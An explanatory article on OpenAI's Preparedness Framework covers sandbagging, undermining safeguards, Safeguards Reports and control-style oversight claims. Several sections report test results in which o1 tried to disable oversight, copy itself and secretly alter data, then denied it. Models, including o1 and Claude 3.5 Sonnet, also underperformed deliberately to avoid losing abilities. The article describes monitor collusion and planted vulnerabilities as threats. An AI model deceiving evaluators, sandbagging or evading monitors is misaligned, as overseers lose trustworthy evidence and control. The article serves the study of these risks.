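# Sandbagging, undermining safeguards and safeguards reports in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

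## The Preparedness Framework before April 2025

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for deciding whether a new AI model is too dangerous to release or develop further. OpenAI published a first version in December 2023 and a second in April 2025. Under both, the company tests its models for a short list of dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and requires protective measures once a model crosses a threshold. The second version also named ways a model could itself defeat this process. One is sandbagging, or performing differently in a test than in real use, usually worse, so that the test results are misleading. Another is undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving overseers or sabotaging the code meant to restrain the model.

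Policies of this kind are called frontier safety frameworks, where "frontier" refers to the most capable current models. A developer writes down in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous, how it will look for them, and what it will do if it finds them. Google DeepMind's framework is built around "critical capability levels", and Google DeepMind (2025) added a set of "tracked" levels to it in April 2026. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but the law now requires some of what they cover. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit new rules in California and the European Union, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

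### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set up a chain of responsibility that the second version largely kept. A Preparedness team ran the tests and sent monthly reports to the bodies above it. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which draws its members from across the company, reviewed the evidence and recommended what to do. OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or a designee) then decided, and the board of directors could reverse the decision.

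SAG advises the leadership but has no veto. The leadership appoints its members and chair, normally for a year at a time, and can make decisions without consulting it. Both versions of the framework state, in nearly the same words, that SAG has no power to "filibuster".

The board provides the outside check, and since 2024 it has done so through a Safety and Security Committee. When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee, it could only make recommendations to the full board, and its members included Sam Altman, the chief executive, whose decisions it was meant to review. Altman left the committee that September. According to Fortune (2024), it gained the authority to supervise safety evaluations and delay launches at the same time, under a new chair, the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter. Fortune (2025) described it as a four-person panel with the power to halt a release. The committee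 now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021.

*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

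### Four categories and four levels

The 2023 framework dealt with catastrophic risk, which OpenAI defined as any risk that could kill or severely harm many people, or do economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracked four categories:

- cybersecurity
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- persuasion
- model autonomy

OpenAI rated a model Low, Medium, High or Critical in each category. In the weapons category, a model reached Medium if it gave meaningful help to existing experts in making a known threat. It reached High if it gave such help to anyone with basic training in a relevant field, or enabled an expert to develop a new kind of threat. OpenAI would deploy a model only if its risk after safety measures was Medium or below, and would continue developing it only if that risk was High or below. It would also strengthen its security against theft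 of the model by the time the risk before safety measures reached High.

Of the four categories, model autonomy matters most for what came later, because it was the only one mainly about what a model might do on its own.

| Level | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| Low | Take single actions when someone explicitly tells it to |
| Medium | Reliably chain varied actions and acquire resources, such as a rented server; or complete well-specified coding tasks on a small, self-contained code base |
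| High | Carry out open-ended, novel machine-learning work on a production code base, to a degree that marks a significant step towards self-improvement |
| Critical | Survive and replicate profitably with minimal instruction; or copy itself out past current security; or conduct AI research with full autonomy |

OpenAI's rationale for the Critical level was that a model able to survive outside the company's systems would be very hard to control and might adapt to attempts to shut it down. The 2023 text therefore addressed the risk of a runaway model, which OpenAI proposed to assess by measuring whether a model had the necessary skills. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the document on the whole but thought the Critical thresholds and the High threshold for autonomy were too high. He also observed that the scheme depended on people honouring its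 spirit and not gaming the metrics.

The 2023 text has very little on whether a model would be inclined to use such skills. For models at the Critical level, OpenAI asked for "dependable evidence" that the model was aligned enough not to start tasks of that severity unless explicitly instructed to, but it did not describe what such evidence would look like. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the 2025 revision, called this the "one extremely frustrating sentence on alignment" in the old version.

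### Capability and propensity

A model's capability is what it is able to do, and its propensity is what it tends to do. A model may be able to write malicious code but almost never write any. An exam is a reasonable way to find out whether someone can do accounts but a poor way to find out whether they will embezzle, and a model's capability and propensity likewise call for different evidence.

Frontier safety frameworks are based mainly on capability, because if a model cannot do a dangerous thing, nobody needs to worry about its intentions or its user's. Testers have to infer capability from behaviour, so a low score shows inability only if they drew out the model's full performance, a process called elicitation.

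Elicitation is difficult even when a model is not sandbagging. OpenAI (2024) gives an example in the o1 system card, the safety document it published with the model on 5 December 2024. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested an early version of o1 on long computer tasks. With simple supporting software, the model seemed to do worse than a rival already on the market. After METR adapted the software slightly, o1 beat that rival's earlier score and performed about as well as people given two hours per task. METR still attributed about 70% of the remaining failures to probably spurious causes, such as misusing the tools. OpenAI accordingly described its own results as a lower bound on what the model could do.

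All of this assumes that the obstacles are technical. If the model itself tends to hold back, the capability measurement also reflects that propensity, and better software may not remove its effect.

### Why testing the safeguarded model again tells little

The 2023 framework also used capability tests to judge whether safeguards worked. OpenAI first tested a model without safeguards, trying to reach the "worst known case" with tailored prompts and versions fine-tuned for the misuse in question. It then ran the same evaluations with the safeguards in place. OpenAI treated the drop from the "pre-mitigation" to the "post-mitigation" score as the measure of the safeguards' effect, and the post-mitigation score determined whether it could release the model.

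The 2023 document illustrates the logic with a sample scorecard of invented results. In it, a model can buy extra server space before mitigation. After mitigation, it tries the same test and fails, and its autonomy rating drops from Medium to Low.

In the change log to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI called this approach "flawed" and replaced it with a separate assessment of each safeguard. It did not explain the flaw at length, but part of the problem is that repeating the capability test does not assess safeguards outside the model. Much of the protection against misuse comes from these safeguards, which include monitoring and account bans. The test also shows only how the model responds to the attempts the testers thought of.

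The problem is harder with a model that chooses how to behave. In the imaginary server purchase, the model may have failed because the safety measures removed the ability, because it kept the ability but acquired a settled disposition not to use it, or because it recognised a test and held back for the occasion. The score is the same in all three cases, and in the last, testers cannot use it to predict what happens after release. Safety training between the two runs could make matters worse by teaching the model what testers hope to see. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) makes much the same point about training against deception, which may remove the behaviour or teach the model to hide it better, two outcomes that look alike from the outside.

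For o1, SAG gave the versions with and without safeguards the same ratings, to err on the side of caution. It rated both Medium overall, with Medium for persuasion and weapons and Low for cybersecurity and autonomy.

### The tests published with o1

Until 2024, the idea that a model might deceive its testers was mostly theoretical. The o1 system card included results from tests for "scheming" by Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive AI. Apollo uses the term to mean covertly pursuing goals that differ from those of the developer or user.

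In these tests o1 received a goal, with a strong instruction to pursue it, and a task to carry out on a computer by itself. In the course of the task it came across unambiguous evidence that its developer or user wanted something else. It could then adopt their goal, pursue its own openly, or pursue its own in secret. Apollo built the scenarios so that secrecy would work best. It also ran a version in which the model received the goal without the insistence on it. The system card gives these rates:

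| Behaviour | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 | o1, goal given without insistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to disable oversight | 0% | 4% | 5% | 1% |
| Tried to copy itself elsewhere | 0% | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| Secretly altered data | 0% | 26% | 19% | 6% |

When Apollo asked o1 about having done one of these things, the model denied it or made up an explanation nearly every time. In 37% of scenarios, o1 followed the developer's goal when it believed it was being evaluated and switched to its own when it believed it was deployed with little oversight, which bears directly on the problem of repeated testing.

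These numbers are very weak evidence of what o1 did in ordinary use, because Apollo designed the situations to bring the behaviour out. Apollo also saw only brief summaries of the model's reasoning, because OpenAI kept the full text hidden. In a separate check, OpenAI used another model to look for deception in about 100,000 responses from o1-preview to synthetic ChatGPT prompts. It flagged 0.17% of them, and found no case in which the model deceived for any reason other than to satisfy the user's request. Apollo thought catastrophic outcomes unlikely because o1 did not seem capable enough of acting on its own, but it had not designed its tests to settle that. Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, told TIME that results like these are fragile and "often wrong by 50%", but not usually by 90%. The column without insistence comes closest in the table to measuring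 propensity, but even there the scenario supplied the conflict. The tests did establish that o1 had the capability, and that GPT-4o had not shown it in the same scenarios.

Apollo's own paper, published the same day, included a test of deliberate underperformance. By TIME's account, the researchers gave several models the goal of advancing mathematical research and asked them to do as well as they could on a simple maths test. The models learned from files they read along the way that if they scored above 50%, the developers would remove their mathematical abilities. This incentive to do badly made a statistically significant difference to the scores of three models, including o1. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 99% right when trying to do well and 34% when it had a motive to fail. Sonnet and another Anthropic model, Claude 3 Opus, deliberately underperformed even when Apollo had not given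 them the research goal. Sonnet could also do so without first writing out its reasoning, so reading the reasoning would not have exposed it.

Every threshold in the framework relied on the assumption that a low score meant a weak model. That assumption failed in the maths test, although the test was contrived and very different from a weapons evaluation.

The 2023 framework had no obvious category for findings like Apollo's. It treated deception as part of persuasion, a skill at influencing people, and OpenAI's own test in that area was a game in which one model tries to trick another into saying a codeword. OpenAI reported Apollo's results in the o1 system card under external testing, separately from the Preparedness evaluations. It based o1's Low rating for autonomy on interview questions for research engineers, software repairs, machine-learning competitions and tasks such as setting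 up a server.

### Good values or good safeguards

There are broadly two ways to argue that a capable model is safe when it might act against its overseers. One is to argue that it would not do the harmful thing because training has made it honest and well disposed. The 2023 sentence on alignment calls for this kind of argument. Its weakness is that the evidence is largely the model's observed good behavior, and a scheming model would also behave well while observed.

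The alternative is control-style reasoning, which judges safeguards on the assumption that the model may be trying to defeat them. Ryan Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues at Redwood Research proposed it under the name "AI control" in December 2023, the same month OpenAI published its first framework. Such an argument can succeed without anyone knowing the model's goals, which is useful if, as Shlegeris told TIME a year later, developers are "reasonably likely" to end up unable to tell whether powerful AIs are scheming against them. However, safeguards that work against one model may fail against a more capable one.

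OpenAI replaced the 2023 framework on 15 April 2025, just over four months after the o1 results. The new version added Research Categories, which include sandbagging and undermining safeguards, and replaced the second round of scores with Safeguards Reports. OpenAI later described sandbagging and undermining safeguards as "scheming-related". The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the 2024 tests had some influence on the changes. OpenAI noted in the system card for o3 and o4-mini that it was the first to appear under the new version.

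## How the April 2025 revision defines sandbagging, undermining safeguards and autonomy

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous capabilities into Tracked Categories and Research Categories. The three Tracked Categories are biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. They have High and Critical thresholds, and OpenAI measures them before every deployment the framework covers. The five Research Categories, which have no thresholds, are long-range autonomy, sandbagging, autonomous replication and adaptation, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological capability.

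### The five criteria for tracking

OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates meets all of these criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal pathway from frontier AI to a severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
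- **Net new:** without frontier AI, and with the tools available in about 2021, nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of perpetrator.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

OpenAI credits Meta with part of this list. Meta (2025) published a framework in February 2025 with four criteria: plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI added "measurable", although Meta, in its first criterion, had already called for threat scenarios that testers could simulate.

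The added criterion, "measurable", concerns the state of OpenAI's tests, while the other four concern the harm. A capability can therefore be plausible, severe and irreversible and still go untracked because nobody has worked out how to test for it. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, object that a capability can enable severe harm without being measurable, net new or irremediable. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, argues that a need for more research does not make a risk go away. He wants OpenAI to define High and Critical levels for the Research Categories anyway, judge them qualitatively for now, and treat a suspected High capability as High.

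The practical case for the criterion is that a threshold will not trigger anything if no test can detect when a model has crossed it. Meta defended its own list on similar grounds, as a way to keep its framework implementable and its decisions based on evidence. This argument is weakest for sandbagging, because a model that is good at sandbagging spoils the measurements OpenAI would need to track it.

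### Two grounds for a Research Category

OpenAI gives two reasons for placing a capability in a Research Category. Either the capability needs more research and threat modelling before anyone can measure it rigorously, or it poses no direct risk but could, as it advances, weaken the safeguards OpenAI relies on for tracked risks. OpenAI does not say which reason applies to each category, but its explanations make this fairly clear for most of them.

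Sandbagging and undermining safeguards both meet the criterion of weakening other protections. A model that conceals its knowledge of biology causes harm only if OpenAI then releases it without the safeguards that knowledge requires. Sandbagging weakens protections indirectly, by damaging the evidence that triggers safeguards, but the result is much the same.

Autonomous replication and long-range autonomy both come from the old Model Autonomy category, and OpenAI considered their threat models "not yet sufficiently mature" for tracking. From the old category, it chose to track only self-improvement, because a rapid and hard-to-track acceleration of AI research seemed plausible, net new and potentially irremediable. Nuclear and radiological capability is a Research Category because OpenAI cannot fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information.

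Both grounds apply to long-range autonomy. Its threat model is immature, and OpenAI warns in the entry for High cybersecurity capability that a model with both that capability and long-range autonomy might bypass sandboxing or monitoring. That could compromise the company's ability to track and mitigate every other risk.

Mowshowitz argues that a threat to safeguards is not a lesser kind of risk, because OpenAI intends to release models that would be dangerous without safeguards, so anything that weakens them can lead to severe harm. This argument is hard to rebut within the framework, which lets OpenAI deploy a High model only if its safeguards hold. Goldman and Kahn (2025), however, reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that some safety experts praised the clearer categories and the new emphasis on autonomous replication and safeguard evasion.

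### Sandbagging, phrase by phrase

OpenAI defines sandbagging as a model's "ability and propensity" to make safety or capability evaluations invalid, because its behaviour in them "significantly diverges from performance under real conditions".

"Ability and propensity" means that a model must both be able to sandbag and tend to do it. A definition based on ability alone would cover almost any capable model, since almost all of them can give wrong answers when told to.

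The definition refers to "safety or capability evaluations", which are different kinds of test. A capability evaluation might test whether a model can find the fault in a laboratory protocol, and a sandbagging model does worse than it could. In a safety evaluation, such as a check on whether the model refuses harmful requests, a misleading model might behave better than it normally would. The word "diverges" covers both cases. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes sandbagging as "intentionally underperforming", which is narrower because it leaves out good behaviour put on for a test and adds an intention that the definition does not mention.

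When o1 switched goals in Apollo's tests according to whether it believed it was being evaluated, its behaviour fitted the definition but not the gloss. Because the definition leaves out intention, it also covers a model that has merely learned to answer differently when a prompt looks like an exam. Testers would not have to show that the model had a plan, which is an advantage because they have no reliable way to do so.

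OpenAI does not quantify "significantly". "Performance under real conditions" is harder to apply, because evaluations take place before release, when there is no real-world performance to compare them with. For the most dangerous capabilities, the comparison may never be possible, since OpenAI cannot responsibly wait to see how much a deployed model helps someone make a pathogen. Testers have to infer the divergence from signs within testing, such as a score that jumps when they change the elicitation method.

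The validity condition limits the category to differences that would mislead someone. A model might write longer answers in tests than in ordinary use without misleading anyone about what it can do. Poor supporting software, such as the software that held o1 back in METR's first run, would not count as sandbagging either, because the model would do just as badly with the same software outside the test.

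### Undermining safeguards, phrase by phrase

OpenAI defines undermining safeguards as the "ability and propensity for the model to act to undermine safeguards placed on it". It gives a non-exhaustive list of examples: deception, collusion with oversight models, and sabotage over time, such as planting vulnerabilities in safeguards code.

The phrase "for the model to act" separates this category from misuse by limiting it to cases where the model itself works against a safeguard. A user who talks a model out of its refusals also defeats a safeguard, but OpenAI deals with that under malicious users.

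"Colluding with oversight models" is possible only where developers use one AI system to monitor another, which OpenAI lists among its possible safeguards. If the monitor deliberately lets through something it should flag, the safeguard has failed even though nobody has disabled it.

The phrase "over time" extends the category beyond single acts. A model that writes software for its developer could weaken a protection through a series of changes, none of which would look alarming by itself. The example of safeguards code also shows that OpenAI was thinking of models used inside the company as well as products used by customers.

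The phrase "placed on it" is less clear. Read literally, it covers only safeguards on the model itself, but a coding model might weaken code that will restrain its successor. The wording does not settle whether the definition covers this, although the example of planted vulnerabilities suggests that OpenAI would want it to.

The two scheming-related categories, sandbagging and undermining safeguards, can overlap. If OpenAI tests a monitor by asking a model to defeat it, and the model deliberately holds back, the model has sandbagged the test and made the monitor look stronger than it is.

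### Why the autonomy categories leave out propensity

OpenAI defines long-range autonomy and autonomous replication as abilities and doesn't mention propensity. The definition of replication shows why, since it applies "whether when explicitly instructed, or at its own initiative". A criminal could deliberately release an autonomous model, so the danger exists even if the model would never begin on its own. Sandbagging is different because someone who wants help with an attack wants the model to perform at its best, so the ability to sandbag becomes a problem mainly when the model is inclined to use it.

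OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long sequence of actions "sufficient to realize a 'High' threat model", such as a cyberattack. The sequence includes successfully manipulating people when needed. A model that can work unaided for a week on a company's accounts does not meet this definition on that basis alone, because the actions must be enough to cause harm at the "High" level. An evaluator would need evidence that the model can sustain long tasks and is skilled in the dangerous field, and OpenAI sets no score for either. Mowshowitz considers autonomy a more general problem than this definition allows. He also points out that producing autonomy, which OpenAI is studying as a risk, is one of the company's central research goals.

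Autonomous replication and adaptation is the ability to survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources to sustain and expand operations, and commit illegal acts that together cause severe harm. OpenAI joins these conditions with "and", so a model must meet all of them. The 2023 framework joined its conditions for Critical autonomy with "or", and did not require proof of severe harm. The new definition also applies only if the model does all this without using capabilities from the Tracked Categories. Mowshowitz first thought this excluded replication by a model that uses, for instance, hacking skills, but then received assurances that OpenAI did not mean this. OpenAI probably wanted to avoid counting one danger twice, but the wording does not make that clear. Mowshowitz wanted OpenAI to track replication immediately, and cited the RepliBench benchmark, published the same week, as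 evidence that models were already close.

### The potential responses

OpenAI sets a "potential response" beside each definition:

| Research Category | Potential response |
|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | If a model is High or Critical in any Tracked Category, require a Safeguards Report on misalignment; set further deployment milestones as the category matures |
| Sandbagging | Use elicitation that overcomes it, or a conservative upper bound on the results the model would get without sandbagging |
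| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Convert it to a Tracked Category |
| Undermining safeguards | If a model is High or Critical in any Tracked Category, require a safeguards case that is robust to the ability or propensity discovered |
| Nuclear and radiological | Heighten safeguards in consultation with the US government |

The entry for long-range autonomy can be read in at least two ways. Its only stated condition is a High or Critical rating, so on a literal reading every model with such a rating needs a report on misalignment. Its place in the table suggests that the model must also have long-range autonomy. AI Lab Watch leaned towards this second reading but thought the text unclear. OpenAI now routinely treats its main models as High in biology, so on the literal reading they would all need the report, even without long-range autonomy.

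The response to replication is a change to the framework. OpenAI does not specify what finding would prompt the conversion, or how a model that can replicate should be handled while the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and the leadership consider the amendment.

Mowshowitz objects most strongly to the response for undermining safeguards. If a model with dangerous capabilities is trying to defeat its safeguards, he argues, the company should not consider releasing it, let alone add more safeguards and call the result robust. His argument is persuasive for a model with a demonstrated propensity to undermine safeguards, but less so for one that has shown only the ability, perhaps in a contrived test under instruction. The entry covers both cases, because OpenAI writes "and/or" here where the definition has "and". The entry also does not require anyone to release the model, and SAG can still conclude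 that no available safeguard is good enough.

### Whether the column binds OpenAI

The heading "Potential response" is weaker than the language OpenAI uses for tracked risks, where models that reach High "must have" sufficient safeguards before deployment. It suggests that the entries are steps OpenAI expects to consider, though someone could read them as settled plans because they use firm verbs, such as "require" and "convert".

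OpenAI makes firmer promises just before the table, where it says it "will" develop the threat models further, advance the science of measurement and invest in rigorous evaluations, and share summaries of its findings with the public "where feasible". SAG will also receive periodic reviews of each category and decide whether to recommend changes to OpenAI's practices or to the framework. In the change log, OpenAI uses the word "commit" for the work on threat models and measurement but does not mention publishing summaries.

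These duties only require OpenAI to do research. If it fulfilled all of them and discovered that a model sandbags, this part of the text would still leave it free to choose how to respond. The framework's general rules give some protection, because SAG has to judge thresholds on all the available evidence, including the soundness of the evaluation methods. It could hardly treat a score as sound after finding that the model had held back.

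Under the main disclosure rule, OpenAI promises to publish the results of capability evaluations for each Tracked Category. AI Lab Watch pointed out that the rule does not name the Research Categories, and doubted whether OpenAI would measure those capabilities at all. OpenAI has since published some of this work. Its December 2025 system card for GPT-5.2 has a section headed "Research Category Update: Sandbagging". The July 2026 card for GPT-5.6 has one section on sandbagging and another on undermining safeguards, and both include tests by outside organisations.

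Coggins and colleagues argue that the whole framework is optional. They sorted its provisions by whether they allow, encourage, request or demand an action, and found that it requests, but does not demand, evaluations for the Tracked Categories and research on some other risks. Their main reason is that OpenAI's leadership can bypass SAG or reject its advice. They also cited Sam Altman's co-leadership of the board's safety committee, but he had left it a year earlier. By their standard, almost any policy that a company's leaders can set aside amounts to a request. Differences in wording still have some effect inside OpenAI, because any employee can report a suspected violation. Deploying a High model without sufficient safeguards would be a clear breach, but an employee would have a much weaker complaint if OpenAI did not carry out a "potential response".

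The column probably carries little direct legal weight either. OpenAI designates its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under California's frontier AI law, so the law's duties for published frameworks apply to that document. The 2025 definitions also may not last. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (August 2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework.

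### A worked example of the sandbagging response

Of the five responses, the one for sandbagging is the easiest to try out with numbers. Suppose an automated test has an indicative threshold of 60%, meaning a score OpenAI has fixed in advance as a sign that a model may have reached High. (A real threshold of this kind appears in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026): 36.4% on a test of troubleshooting laboratory protocols, the 80th-percentile score among 12 experts with PhDs.)

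The imaginary model scores 45%. Testers suspect it is holding back, improve their elicitation, and get 58%. They estimate its real performance could be as high as 64%, because they may still have missed something.

| Figure used | Compared with the 60% threshold | What SAG could do |
|---|---|---|
| First score, 45% | 15 points below | Conclude that the model is not High and recommend no further action |
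| Score after better elicitation, 58% | 2 points below | The same, by a narrow margin |
| Upper bound, 64% | 4 points above | Order a deeper investigation, or treat the model as High and require safeguards before release |

The model is equally capable in all three rows. Using the upper bound instead of a plain score changes SAG's question from whether the evidence shows a dangerous level of ability to whether it can rule one out. Passing 60% would not determine the rating, because SAG also weighs other evidence, but SAG could no longer cite the score as a reason to do nothing.

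Elsewhere in version 2, OpenAI treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. AI Lab Watch objected that such tests are meant to find an upper bound, and that OpenAI should add a safety buffer to its scores. The sandbagging response does something close to this, but only when someone has found or suspects sandbagging. OpenAI later became more cautious in general. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* refers to "appropriate safety margins" and describes treating models as having crossed a threshold when OpenAI could not rule this out. It had already treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

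Justifying the 64% is the hard part. Ordinary statistics can produce that figure without any allowance for concealment. On a 260-question test, a score of 58% has a 95% confidence interval of about 52% to 64%. This interval accounts for luck in which questions came up, but it assumes the model tried to answer all of them.

To allow for sandbagging, testers need to estimate how much ability the model is hiding. If *s* is the observed score and *h* is the share of questions the model could answer but deliberately gets wrong, its real ability is *s* / (1 − *h*). With an observed score of 58%, the model passes the 60% threshold if *h* is more than about 3%. An upper bound of 64% is valid only if *h* is no more than about 9%. In Apollo's maths test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score dropped from 99% to 34%, which implies an *h* of about 66%. If the imaginary model could hide that much, its 58% would be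 compatible with a perfect score.

OpenAI has to estimate *h*, because if it always assumed the worst, every model would cross every threshold and the tests would be useless. Its main evidence is the behaviour of the model that may be hiding something. The rise from 45% to 58% may mean that the model was sandbagging or that the first prompts were poor, but it doesn't show that 58% is the limit in either case. Fine-tuning might raise the score further. Version 2 mentions fine-tuning only as an example of what to do when OpenAI plans to release a model's weights, and Goldman and Kahn quote Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticising the company for no longer requiring tests of fine-tuned models.

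Refusals are a simpler version of the same problem. When OpenAI judges whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts refused questions as correct answers, so that refusing does not make a model look incapable. GPT-5.3-Codex refused or gave a deliberately limited answer to 8.3% of the questions in one biology test, so the correction could add at most 8.3 percentage points. Testers can calculate this limit because they can count refusals, whereas a deliberate wrong answer can look exactly like an honest mistake.

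Mowshowitz expected the upper bound to be "insufficiently conservative exactly when it matters", even if someone noticed the sandbagging. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that, when testers pushed it to evade monitoring, its GPT-6 Astra model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected.

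## What a safeguards report must show about a misaligned model

When SAG decides that a model has reached High, or cannot rule it out, OpenAI has to show in a Safeguards Report that its safeguards are strong enough for the planned deployment. OpenAI notes that its use of Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports parallels Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

OpenAI considers separate safeguards for two of the main ways a dangerous ability can lead to severe harm. A malicious user can exploit the model, or a misaligned model can cause the harm autonomously. An appendix on misaligned models also mentions subversion by an adversary, so a coding agent hijacked by an outsider would seem to count as misaligned for this purpose, even if its training was sound.

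### How OpenAI builds the report

OpenAI starts work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal rating. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. List the plausible ways in which the severe harm could come about in this deployment.
2. For each of these routes, choose safeguards that would address it, including any that OpenAI still has to build.
3. For each safeguard, choose a way to measure how well it works and set an efficacy threshold, meaning the result it has to reach.
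4. Write the report, which should map each route to its safeguards and security controls, give the evidence that they work, assess the remaining risk and state any notable limitations.
5. Submit the report to SAG.

OpenAI sets no efficacy thresholds in the framework, so each report needs its own. The system card for GPT-5.3-Codex gives an example for misuse. OpenAI required a filter to catch at least 90% of conversations about cybersecurity. A second system then judged which of those conversations were dangerous. On a deliberately difficult test set, it caught 77.8% of the relevant user prompts and 88.8% of the relevant model responses. OpenAI published no pass mark for this second system, so outsiders can't tell whether it met a standard set in advance.

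OpenAI expects to reuse existing safeguards for most deployments, with few additions and little new stress-testing. Reuse is easier to justify for misuse, because the likely attackers are much the same from one release to the next. When the threat is the model itself, each new model is a new adversary, and a monitor that reliably caught the previous model's misbehavior may miss the new model's. The framework still requires new work if a deployment could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses.

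### What SAG and the leadership can decide

SAG reads the Safeguards Report alongside the Capabilities Report and the threat model. It then has three options:

- find that it is confident in the safeguards, and recommend deployment
- ask for further evaluation of how well the safeguards work
- find the safeguards insufficient, and recommend different deployment conditions or additional or better safeguards

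In each case, the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. When OpenAI announced the revision, it promised stronger requirements for what this phrase means in practice. The framework still doesn't define it with a probability or confidence level, and leaves the judgement to SAG.

SAG must also try to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while mitigating the risk. Coggins and colleagues interpret this as a request for undisruptive advice, and point out that the leadership controls the resources for risk evaluations. But because the recommendations must mitigate the risk, SAG can recommend something disruptive if nothing milder would work.

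OpenAI's leadership can decide without SAG and can also accept any remaining risk. This power is in tension with the rule that a High model "must have" sufficient safeguards before deployment. The two are consistent if leadership may accept only the risk that remains once the safeguards are sufficient, but OpenAI does not state that limit.

SAG also considers the risk that other developers' models already create. If another company released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could lower its own requirements in that area. It would have to judge that lowering them did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, and stay more protective than the other company. This reasoning makes sense for misuse, because a person OpenAI turns away could use the other company's model instead, but it hardly applies to misalignment, because the other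 company's release does not make an unsafe agent on OpenAI's own network less dangerous.

### The five claims

For misaligned models, the safeguards should sufficiently minimise the risk that a model circumvents human control and oversight and carries out severe harm. OpenAI can meet this standard by showing that at least one of five claims addresses each "plausible known" route to such harm.

| Claim | Suggested safeguards | Suggested evidence |
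|---|---|---|
| **Lack of autonomous capability:** the model cannot carry out the harmful task by itself | None, because the claim is about ability | Tests of long-range autonomy |
| **Value alignment:** the model applies human values in new settings without instructions, and shows minimal signs of deception or scheming | Training in values that carry over to new situations; methods that read or adjust the model's internal workings | Red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour; no significant failures in earlier deployments |
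| **Instruction alignment:** the model follows instructions, even vague ones, and those instructions rule out severe harm | Training to follow instructions and rank them by authority; a thorough specification of behaviour; training to avoid unnecessary risk | Large-scale use, or realistic tests, in which the model consistently does what the user wants |
| **System oversight:** people and AI monitors detect and prevent harmful actions | An AI monitor; compulsory human approval; readable reasoning; a log that nobody can edit | A high detection rate against an adversarial agent; studies of whether people act on alerts in time; deadlines for later reviews |
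| **System architecture:** the model lacks the access or persistence it would need | Limits on internet access, tools, credentials, files and memory | Red-teaming of the restrictions; tests against weaker versions of them |

OpenAI presents all this as illustration, not a checklist, and warns that many of the techniques need further research. It adds that safeguards against misuse, such as training a model to resist harmful requests, can also limit how a misaligned model uses its own abilities or another model's.

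**Lack of autonomous capability** is the simplest claim, because if a model cannot carry out the harm, no other safeguard has to work. But it is hard to prove. In February 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust evaluations or thresholds for long-range autonomy and was relying on substitutes.

OpenAI made an argument of this kind for GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026, reporting no evidence that the model had the long-range autonomy it would need to escape or to sabotage research. It based this on substitute tests such as TerminalBench and on its internal use of similar models, which had shown limited ability to stay coherent and hold on to a goal. Finding no evidence of autonomy is reasonable support for the claim, but weaker than a test that rules autonomy out. The claim also won't hold for long, since OpenAI is trying to make its models more autonomous. After testing GPT-5.3-Codex,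 Apollo Research cautioned that the model's growing skill at sabotage might reduce confidence in safety arguments that rest mainly on inability.

**Value alignment and instruction alignment** are easy to confuse. If a user tells an agent to free up space on a server, instruction alignment concerns whether it deletes the files the user had in mind, while value alignment concerns whether it spares the only backup of someone else's work even if nobody mentioned backups.

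The instruction claim also depends on the instructions ruling out the routes to severe harm, because even a perfectly obedient model could cause harm if they had a gap. OpenAI suggests ruling out these routes through its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave.

For both claims, the suggested evidence is mostly good behaviour in tests or in use. OpenAI also names some findings that would count against a model, such as trying to escape a container or lying to appease a user, and it learns more from failures like these than from a clean record.

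**System oversight** is the claim closest to control-style reasoning. Testers can train an agent to be as adversarial as they like, or play the agent themselves, and count how often the monitor catches them. In addition to detection, OpenAI wants either automatic blocking or studies showing that people with the relevant expertise understand the alerts and act on them before significant harm occurs.

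OpenAI has given one public indication of how strict its standard is. By February 2026 it had been monitoring its internally deployed coding models for five months, but it reviewed their activity only after they had acted. OpenAI stated that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment, because it neither protected against harm nor prevented a model from subverting other safeguards. The appendix lists after-the-fact review among its suggested safeguards, so such review can evidently support the oversight claim but is not enough on its own.

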